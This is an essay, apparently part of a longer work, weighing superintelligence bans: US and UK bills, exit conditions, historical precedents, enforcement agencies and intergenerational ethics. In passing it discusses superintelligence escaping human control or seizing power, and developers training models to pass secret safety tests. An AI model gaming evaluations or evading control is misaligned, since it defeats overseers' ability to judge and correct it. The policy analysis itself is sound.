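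*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal agency is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill's summary gives no condition for ending the ban, which Sanders's office describes as permanent in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

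The summary's definition of superintelligence includes AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's threshold is AI that surpasses those abilities across most fields. Under the summary's definition, a permanent ban would also rule out the genius-level systems that Plan A relies on for alignment research.

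Neither bill looked close to becoming law at the end of 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the British bill's second reading, its first full debate, and called it unlikely to get much further without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the end of November, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out Burnham's alternative, an international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

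In the United States, both versions of the bill went to committees in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

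Even if either bill passed, later legislators could repeal it. The British Parliament can repeal any Act by a simple majority, and Congress can repeal any statute if the president agrees. In ordinary legislation, "permanent" means only that lawmakers haven't said in advance what would change their minds. Some supporters don't seem to take the word literally. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

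An exit condition would still be useful, because later legislators could see what evidence the founders thought was missing and researchers would have a goal.

| Proposal | Who could end the ban | Evidence needed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | No date |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A council led by the United States and China | Solutions to the critical alignment problems | Potentially after decades |
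| Plan A | The United States and China, advised by AI | Near-certainty that human-level AI is aligned, then a method that works for superintelligence | Around 2040 or later |
| Sobel's bill | Parliament, by repeal | None specified | No date |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress and the president, by repeal | None specified | No date |

### Conditions that nobody may ever meet

Critics of conditional bans object that people may never meet the conditions. Some experts will probably always think control is impossible, and a few determined dissenters might be enough to prevent a "broad" consensus. Anyone who wants the ban to continue can also keep asking for more studies. A government could then keep the ban permanently while calling it temporary, without ever having to justify a permanent ban.

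Requiring both scientific consensus and public support makes the wait longer. Suppose in each decade there is a 30% chance that scientists agree and a 40% chance that the public is in favour. If the two are independent, both would happen in 12% of decades, and the average wait would be about 80 years. If the public always followed the scientists, the average wait would be about 33 years.

Public support is also hard to measure. Hardin reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because a person can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first. If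 officials may interpret polls this loosely, those who want to lift the ban will be able to interpret them loosely too.

Nobody has settled whose support counts, either. The Institute polled only Americans, although a failed attempt would kill people everywhere, and no institution could hold a worldwide vote. Tom's Hardware reports that when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the ban after the November elections, a man who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. If majority support were the test, healthier people would make this decision for him.

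Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, replies that it is a requirement for adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That is a modest requirement for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. Drug companies already work under such a rule. A drug that never passes its trials never goes on sale, but few people would say that the regulator had permanently banned it.

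This is a good reply if the test can be passed. Drug regulators approve dozens of new medicines a year, so companies know that a good drug can pass. Nobody has yet passed a test of control over superintelligence, and the decisive evidence might come only from building one. If researchers could meet the standard of proof only by breaking the ban, the ban would be permanent. A demanding standard could still let the ban end if researchers could meet it with theory and weaker systems.

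In the main stopping-rule example, the best wait was 41 years, which gave an 89% chance of success. Lifting the ban after a hundred years, 59 years too late, gives an 82% chance. That is slightly better than lifting it after ten years, 31 years too early, which gives an 80% chance. The ban would have to last about 178 years before people would have done better to build at once.

This supports Russell, as long as the background risk stays low. If it were 1% a year instead of 0.2%, building at once would be better than any ban longer than 28 years. The calculation also leaves out ordinary deaths, and hardly anyone alive today would live to benefit from the 82%.

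### Antarctica, whales and embryos

Governments and scientists have made bans with exit conditions before. The Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991 and in force since 1998, prohibits mining in Antarctica. It replaced a 1988 convention that would have permitted mining under supervision but failed after Australia and France refused to ratify it.

The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The countries with a vote in Antarctic affairs can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can demand a conference to review it. A change would then need the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, and all 26 would have to ratify it. Mining would also stay illegal until a binding system existed for deciding whether to allow it and on what terms.

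If each of the 26 governments were 95% likely to ratify, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 26%. For this reason, the United States insisted that any country be allowed to leave the Protocol, with two years' notice, if an approved change hasn't taken effect within three years. Nobody has formally tried to lift the ban, and the voting countries reaffirmed it in 2016. But few companies want to mine under kilometres of ice, so the ban has hardly faced any pressure.

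Whaling countries have put far more pressure on the ban on commercial whaling. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and to consider setting other limits. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes.

By the early 1990s, the commission's scientists had devised a cautious way to calculate how many whales people could kill without endangering a population, which seemed to be what ending the ban required. The chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the commission wouldn't act on the scientists' advice. The commission accepted the method the next year, but refused to use it until members had agreed on an inspection system, and those talks eventually failed. Many members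 had come to oppose killing whales at all, however many there were.

In 2006, the International Whaling Commission passed a resolution calling its pause on commercial whaling no longer necessary, but only by one vote, far short of the three-quarters majority needed to end the pause. Japan lost another vote in 2018 and left the commission the following year to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway was exempt because it had formally objected to the original decision, and it has hunted commercially since 1993. The ban was meant to be temporary but has now lasted 40 years for the members that accept it, while some of the countries that most wanted to hunt whales still do.

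This record supports the critics of conditional bans, because the ban stayed in place after researchers had largely solved the scientific problem. It also suggests that a country may leave a ban if it loses hope that the ban will be legally lifted. Norway and Japan each kill a few hundred whales a year, so most whales remain protected. But if one country left a ban on superintelligence and built it, other countries' compliance would not protect them.

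The closest match to the Statement on Superintelligence is a restriction on heritable genome editing, or altering an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The organisers had no authority to enforce this, and no particular body could declare that the conditions were met.

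Experts began to relax the harder condition within fourteen months. In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible under strict criteria. It wanted the public to take part in the discussion but no longer required broad consensus. A future committee eager to lift a ban on superintelligence could drop the requirement for public support in the same way.

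In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Neither of the 2015 conditions had been met. Other scientists condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. The breach seems to have strengthened the restriction. Recovery would also be possible if someone illegally trained a dangerous but controllable AI, but not if someone lost control of a superintelligence.

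In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited using genetically edited embryos to start a pregnancy, some with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still called heritable genome editing "unacceptable at this time". In 2025, three professional bodies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international ban.

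None of these three restrictions has ended, but they are famous partly because they lasted. Biologists lifted another one quickly. In July 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The scientists who wanted to do the experiments also judged the danger, which made agreement easier and the judgement less independent. They could also start with weakened bacteria and learn from small accidents. People who wanted to lift a ban on superintelligence could learn this way from weaker systems, but not from the superintelligence itself.

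### How long policies last

Individual cases can't show how often a policy outlasts its reasons. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured this more systematically in *Persistence in Policy* (2023). He took more than 800 policies that had narrowly passed or narrowly failed in American state referendums since 1900, and compared what later happened to the two groups.

A policy that gets 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that gets 49.5%, so which of them becomes law is largely luck. If policies that narrowly pass and those that narrowly fail have very different histories afterwards, the vote itself is probably the cause. Using this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, Freitas-Groff found that passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

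The 40 points are the difference between the two groups, not the share of policies that survive. Legislators repeal some of the policies that narrowly passed and later adopt some that narrowly failed. If 30% of those that failed were in force after forty years, for instance, more than 70% of those that passed would be. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and state legislatures and in referendums in other countries.

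His evidence suggests that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. After the vote, politicians and campaigners move on, and the policy stays whether or not voters would still choose it. A ban on superintelligence could last in the same way. If it worked, there would be no disasters to keep it in the news, and researchers might meet the exit condition without anyone in power noticing. Inattention would also help a decision against a ban last, so if Congress narrowly rejected one in 2027, it might not reconsider for a long time.

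People sometimes repeal a policy quickly when they keep noticing it. The United States prohibited alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed it in 1933, even though amending the Constitution is much harder than changing an ordinary law. Companies that expected enormous profits from superintelligence would keep reminding legislators about the ban, at least until they closed or moved into other businesses. So neglect is more likely to keep a ban in place after fifty years than after ten.

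An expiry date would make legislators vote again to keep the ban, but it wouldn't make them look carefully at the evidence. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in a yearly spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials that would involve genome-edited embryos. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks, and Congress has kept renewing it.

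An expiry date also creates the risk that legislators will be deadlocked when it arrives, and the ban will end even though nobody has shown that control methods are adequate. In the stopping-rule example, lifting a ban decades too early did more harm than lifting it decades too late, which is a reason to have the ban continue by default. Governments could keep the ban open-ended and require a public review every few years, in which officials compare the evidence with the exit condition and publish their reasons. ControlAI already proposes something similar for emergency orders, and Parliament could extend it to the ban.

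### Inspectors who never leave

Any agency that enforced a ban would need considerable power, and some people fear that it would keep that power permanently. This argument arose in Bloomington, Indiana, in November 2026, when the city council voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence and the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ordinance. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she was especially troubled that the city might have to monitor private digital activity.

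A worldwide ban would require much more inspection. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. Governments would restrict some kinds of research and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch people doing it in secret. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions or disrupt the project.

In "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies. They see no reason why a ban on superintelligence would lead to totalitarianism when chemical weapons bans and nuclear arms treaties haven't. They also want treaties that stop governments from building superintelligence, so that no state gains a monopoly on it.

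They add that enforcement needn't affect ordinary people much, because advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. That is true now but may not remain so. MIRI's agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If the price of that much computing power fell by 30% a year, as it has in the past, it would be about $14,000 after ten years and $400 after twenty. A rule that at first affected companies would then affect anyone who wanted a good computer.

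Yudkowsky and Soares accept that serious AI development might one day be possible on a laptop, but reply that humanity doesn't have to let chips and algorithms improve that far. But stopping those improvements would mean controlling a large industry and deciding which ideas researchers may pursue. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, thinks halting them completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic progress. Governments would have to either restrict what chip designers may invent or inspect what more and more people do with the chips.

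Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is more dangerous in this respect too. They warn that governments could concentrate power to an extreme degree by using AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and policing. A superintelligence would concentrate power further. A government or company that controlled one could probably overpower everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, people would lose power altogether. An agency of human inspectors would be much weaker than a superintelligence or whoever controlled it, and people could still defy or abolish the agency.

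The comparison is convincing for the first decades of a ban, when the alternative is a race to build superintelligence and inspectors mostly visit data centres. It weakens if the agency's reach has to grow every year. A ban on superintelligence would also leave today's models in use, and an agency could use them to watch people far more cheaply than any past police force could.

The agency might keep the ban going after it was no longer needed, even if all its staff were honest. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could stop a company from observing how they test its AI system, and the government could publish only general conclusions. This secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. But Parliament would then have to rely on the inspectors to say whether AI was still dangerous, and they would keep their jobs only if they said it was. Outside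 scientists couldn't check the inspectors' findings, so they would struggle to form the independent consensus that an exit condition requires.

One remedy is to divide the work. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a House of Commons committee has proposed this for AI safety in general. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk to accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. If governments enforced a ban on superintelligence this way, the inspectors could not set the condition for ending it or judge whether anyone had met that condition. ControlAI's draft instead gives the Home Secretary the power to specify which AI abilities count as warning signs, assess the danger, and send in the inspectors.

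## Whether one generation may decide for the next

Legislators who ban superintelligence can't give orders to people born after they die, who will have their own parliaments and police. So asking whether later generations should be "allowed" to build superintelligence could mean asking whether building it would be right, or whether people now should try to stop them. People alive now can have an opinion on the first question without having any authority over their successors.

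One generation could try three ways of stopping later ones from building superintelligence. It could pass an ordinary law, which a later legislature can repeal. It could entrench the ban, so that changing it takes a very large majority or the agreement of many governments. Or it could destroy the means of building superintelligence, such as chip factories, saved models and technical records.

A conditional ban needs only an ordinary law, but a permanent ban needs at least an entrenched rule, because any new majority could repeal an ordinary law. Even an entrenched rule works only while officials respect it. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, cites a study of 735 past and present constitutions, 28% of which contained clauses that no legal procedure could change. Some of those constitutions are no longer in force, and neither are their unchangeable clauses. A generation that wanted more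 certainty would also have to destroy the means of building superintelligent AI, which later generations could probably rebuild in a few decades.

A failed attempt to build superintelligence could restrict later generations far more than any law, because it might leave nobody able to choose.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces, but not to ruin it. Jefferson argued that if a man could commit his land to paying his debts after his death, he could spend several generations' income from it in his lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.

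He then worked out how long a generation's decisions should last. Using a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after about 19 years, when most of the people who made it are dead, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". With today's lifespans, the same calculation would probably give more than thirty years.

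Jefferson expected the objection that later generations are free anyway, because they can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles. He concluded that a law that expires is easier to manage than one that must be repealed. Freitas-Groff's evidence that narrowly passed policies last for decades supports his view.

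Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), was less strict about ordinary laws. He thought an old law could still have the consent of the living, because they could repeal it and hadn't. But he considered a clause that claims to last for ever void, because it doesn't allow the living to repeal it and so can't have their consent. He was answering Edmund Burke, who had relied on a declaration in which the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine had earlier been closer to Jefferson. According to the Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, he once suggested that no public act should stay in force for more than thirty years.

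The British bill to ban superintelligence has no expiry date. It would still be legitimate under Paine's later test, because Parliament could repeal it, but under Jefferson's test it would lapse after 19 years.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician, wrote most of a draft French constitution of 1793 that took a middle course. Its opening *Déclaration des droits naturels, civils et politiques de l'homme* denied that one generation may subject later ones to its laws. In the constitution's twentieth year, the legislature would have to call a convention to review it, but the existing authorities would carry on until the people had accepted a new one. The constitution that France adopted instead, the *Acte constitutionnel*, kept the sentence about later generations almost unchanged. Voters ratified this constitution, but it never took effect, as an editor's note to the National Convention's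 *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* explains.

### Madison's reply

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied in February 1790 that a government with an expiry date might leave a gap before the next one began. He added that property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the old laws. A ban on superintelligence that lapsed every 19 years would carry the same risk of a gap, since a deadlocked legislature could fail to renew it. Condorcet's version avoids this because the old rules stay in force during the review.

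Madison also disagreed with the principle. He argued that the living have a natural right only to the earth in its natural state. They also inherit everything the dead built on it, and in return they owe something to the people who improved it. A generation may fairly leave its successors a debt, such as one borrowed to repel a conquest whose evils would have lasted for generations, as long as the successors don't owe more than they received.

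A ban can be judged in the same way. It leaves later people paying for inspectors and unable to use a technology, but it also leaves humans in control. If the danger was as great as the ban's founders thought, this burden is much like a debt taken on to repel a conquest. Such a debt can be paid off, but a permanent ban would continue to burden people even after adequate control methods had removed most of the danger. Under Madison's principle, later people therefore have a duty to respect a ban that lasts only until such methods exist, but not a permanent one.

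Madison thought people could consent to old laws by not objecting, and that without this kind of consent no majority could bind a newcomer. Agmon, in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, points out that Jefferson's scheme would also bind some people without their consent, including those who voted against a law and those who reached voting age just after the vote. Since no system obtains everyone's consent, the practical question is how easily the living can change the laws they inherit.

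Later generations can change almost any law, but they could not undo the result of a failed attempt to control superintelligence. Jefferson imagined an earlier generation of French people borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry" on terms that left all the interest to their descendants. He said the descendants should refuse to pay. Nobody could refuse in this way if a superintelligence had already taken control. Jefferson's principle therefore counts against a permanent ban, but even more strongly against a reckless attempt to build superintelligence, which would ruin what later generations inherit instead of just using it.

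### Tying yourself to the mast

People who defend entrenched rules often mention Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly song and had his crew tie him to the mast until the ship had passed. Many writers have treated constitutions as the same kind of precommitment, a way for a nation to protect itself against its own foreseeable mistakes. Jon Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who noted that even the kings of Persia had no power to repeal established laws.

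A government that foresees it would panic if a rival seemed to be getting ahead could precommit to a ban by requiring two votes, several years apart, to lift it. For the first fifteen years or so this would be real self-binding, since most of the people bound by the rule would have been alive when it was made, but a century later the rule would bind only people born after it was made.

Elster had helped popularize the comparison, but in this book he came to doubt it, partly because people in politics usually want to bind their opponents rather than themselves. Waldron (1998) makes a similar objection in *Precommitment and Disagreement*. A drinker who gives a friend his car keys before a party knows that he will later be drunk and wrong. But if a religious woman locks up the books that might shake her faith, gives a friend the key, and later asks for it back because she has begun to have doubts,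 the friend can't refuse without taking sides in her argument with herself. Waldron thinks citizens who disagree about rights are more like this woman than like the drinker.

A later generation that wanted to lift a ban could resemble either the drinker or the doubter. If it had no new evidence and was simply afraid of losing a race, it would be like the drinker. If it had a tested theory of how training gives an AI its goals, it would be like the doubter, and the founders would have no good reason to stop it. An exit condition based on evidence is meant to separate these cases in advance, which an absolute ban cannot do because it treats every later generation like the drinker.

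Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why rules ratified two centuries ago should still have so much power over people's lives. According to reading notes on adambrown.info, he answers that later generations accept an inherited constitution because it protects the procedures they need for making decisions together. This is a better defence of an old ban than the story of Ulysses, because it doesn't assume that the founders and their successors are the same person. This argument works well for a conditional ban, which stops any one generation from taking the choice away from the rest, but less well for a ban meant to be permanent.

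In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) thinks both sides of this debate wrongly assume that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. If she is right, people can be committed to a ban they never voted for, much as they inherit their country's treaties. But this wouldn't show that the ban must be permanent, since countries can withdraw from most treaties.

Tremmel objects to one generation binding another, even when the later one would use its freedom badly. He prefers a commission that reviews the constitution about every 25 years. But he would accept temporary entrenchment in exceptional cases, and notes that Kuwait's constitution ruled out amendments for its first five years and Qatar's for its first ten. A ban on superintelligence could similarly be impossible to lift for fifteen years, after which an ordinary procedure could lift it.

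### The argument that nobody may ever build

If binding later people by law needs a justification, gambling with their lives needs a much stronger one. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people may gamble with what is theirs, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole. Applied to superintelligence, the argument could go like this:

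1. An attempt to build superintelligence puts everyone who would live afterwards at risk.
2. Those people can't consent.
3. Nobody may risk everything other people have, without their consent, for a benefit they could live well without.
4. Any generation that is able to build superintelligence will have successors.
5. So no generation may ever build it.

If this is correct, it rules out leaving the decision to a later generation as well as building superintelligence soon. The people of 2150 may know far more than we do about controlling it, but they will have no more right than we have to put later generations at risk.

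The argument has trouble with extinction, the outcome it seems best suited to. If an attempt killed everyone, later generations would never exist, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. On an impersonal view, the loss of all those lives would still be terrible, but that view also counts the possible gains, so it could permit the gamble if the odds were good enough. The argument is stronger against failures that leave people alive under machines they can't control, because those people would exist and could complain.

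Premise 3 also forbids far more than superintelligence. In the 1940s, physicists building the first atomic bombs considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that it couldn't, and carried on. Later physicists did similar calculations before starting new particle colliders. In each case there was a tiny chance that the calculation was wrong. Someone who thinks the bomb should never have been built may want to forbid that test, but few people want to forbid every collider. A more believable premise would forbid only risks above a certain size. That premise wouldn't imply that nobody may ever build superintelligence, because research might bring the risk below that size.

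Never building superintelligence also affects later generations who haven't consented. Some of them will die of diseases that it could have cured, and all of them will face the background risk. If Ord's estimate for dangers other than AI stayed at 0.09% a year, the chance of losing everything within a thousand years would be about 59%. Jonas himself allowed leaders to risk everything to prevent a supreme evil, though not to improve a life that is already good. If only superintelligence could end the background risk, building it would eventually fall under his exception.

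A defender can reply, citing Aguirre's asymmetry, that only a generation that doesn't build superintelligence is sure to leave the choice to its successors. That supports waiting over building now, but not a permanent ban, which is meant to take that choice away.

The amount of risk matters. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. A person born two centuries after a successful attempt would have little reason to reject a principle that allowed a one-in-a-million risk, particularly if they grew up without cancer or war, but they could easily reject one that allowed a 30% risk just so that their ancestors could benefit sooner.

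Between these extremes, whether builders can defend their decision to later generations depends partly on whose odds they were trying to improve. In the main stopping-rule example, people build at a risk of 3.8% because waiting any longer would make a good outcome less likely. They could defend that decision to their successors, whose chances were also best at that point. The 19% risk in Bostrom's example would be much harder to defend, because people accept it to lengthen their own lives. They are better than Jefferson's borrowers because they share the danger, but someone with five years left to live has little of their own to lose.

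Small risks also add up. If each of a hundred generations took a separate 1% gamble, the chance of surviving them all would be 37%. A generation that asks whether its gamble is small enough should therefore count the other gambles people have taken or are likely to take.

The argument shows that a generation shouldn't decide whether to build superintelligent AI based only on the risk it would accept for itself, though it doesn't rule out ever building such AI.

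### Forbid it, leave it open, or ask everyone

Most defences of a permanent ban rely on the claim that control is impossible, but some rely on the value of human life as it is. In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued that people should refuse technologies such as genetic enhancement and very intelligent machines, because much of the meaning in human lives comes from effort and limits. H.F., writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people can't simply accept the human condition, and described a future of more than ten thousand years in which nobody builds AGI and everyone dies within about a century of being born. By January 2024 H.F. no longer thought that permanently stalling technological progress was realistic, though this leaves open whether people should accept the human condition.

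These are good reasons for a generation to decide for itself not to build superintelligence, but they aren't enough to justify binding later generations, who might value other things and be willing to give up some of the meaning that comes from limits in return for longer lives.

Another article in Condorcet's *Déclaration des droits naturels, civils et politiques de l'homme* supports a stronger defence of a permanent ban. It let people hire out their time but not sell themselves, because a person is not property that anyone can give away. Perhaps, in the same way, no generation may sell humanity into permanent dependence on machines, even if the machines served people well. A ban would then take one option from later people to protect their freedom in everything else. This is the best case for a permanent ban, but if later people could overrule the system and switch it off, they would not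 have sold themselves. The defence therefore still depends on the claim that nobody could control superintelligence, or at least not for long.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a strict ban but not a permanent one. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that people must choose between accepting the risks of AI now and letting civilisation fade out on one planet, and they say they have nothing against AI or technology as such. They hope that humanity's descendants can become whatever they wish, but the descendants won't all wish for the same thing. A person can live longer without forcing the neighbours to do so, but a group that builds a superintelligence changes the world for everybody, including those who didn't want it built.

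Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make this decision deliberately, instead of having it happen by default in a race between companies and nations. He would also want people to have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build superintelligence safely. No institution can yet make such a decision. Even a unanimous vote of everyone on Earth would be fair only among people alive at the time, since children born the following week would have no say. Such a vote would still be a large improvement, because the electorate would include many young people and parents, and few voters would own shares in AI companies. Governments could also appoint someone to argue for later people, as Wales has done since 2016 with its Future Generations Commissioner.

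These last two views fit together fairly well, since Yudkowsky and Soares explain why later generations should have the choice and Aguirre suggests how they should make it. A permanent ban is incompatible with both unless control turns out to be impossible.

### Burying nuclear waste

Governments have had to decide how much choice to leave later generations over nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. They can seal it deep underground, which spares later generations the work of guarding it. Or they can keep it retrievable, so that people can move it if they find a better treatment, want to reuse the fuel or discover a leak.

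In 1995, a committee of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that final disposal of nuclear waste meets the present generation's responsibilities better than stores that need constant supervision, because later societies might neglect them. But it wanted countries to proceed in stages over several decades so that people could change course. It added that retrieving waste from a sealed site would be expensive but not impossible. An agency project that reported in 2011 did not recommend a single retrieval policy for all countries. It advised each country to be clear about the purpose of retrieval and not to let provisions for it weaken the site's long-term safety.

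National rules on retrieving buried nuclear waste differ. American regulations for the proposed site at Yucca Mountain require that operators be able to retrieve the waste for up to 50 years after they start putting it in. French law requires at least 100 years of reversibility, and only a new act of parliament can authorise final closure. Germany wants engineers to be able to recover waste for 500 years after a site closes. Operators put about 126,000 drums into an old German salt mine called Asse without planning for their recovery, and water later leaked in. In 2013 parliament ordered the drums' removal, which will take decades and cost billions of euros.

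A permanent ban on superintelligence looks like sealed disposal of radioactive waste, and a conditional ban like retrievable storage, but a ban protects people only while inspectors enforce it. A sealed repository can protect even people who have forgotten that it exists. A permanent ban would therefore take a choice away from later generations, as sealing waste does, but leave them the burden of enforcing it. That burden would probably grow as computing power became cheaper, whereas radioactive waste becomes less dangerous with time.

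Later generations will also be more tempted to build superintelligence, which could bring enormous wealth and power, than to dig up buried waste. Digging is slow and expensive, so few people will do it without a good reason. If they are wrong, they can usually rebury the waste, but a mistake with superintelligence could be final. Founders who want to leave later people a choice therefore have more reason to make a ban on superintelligence hard to lift than to make waste hard to reach.

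The agency's advice to proceed in stages does apply to AI. Waste managers start with everything accessible and close the site gradually as they gain confidence in it, whereas governments lifting a ban would permit slightly stronger systems at each stage. However, governments couldn't count on reversing the step to a system able to defeat their control methods.
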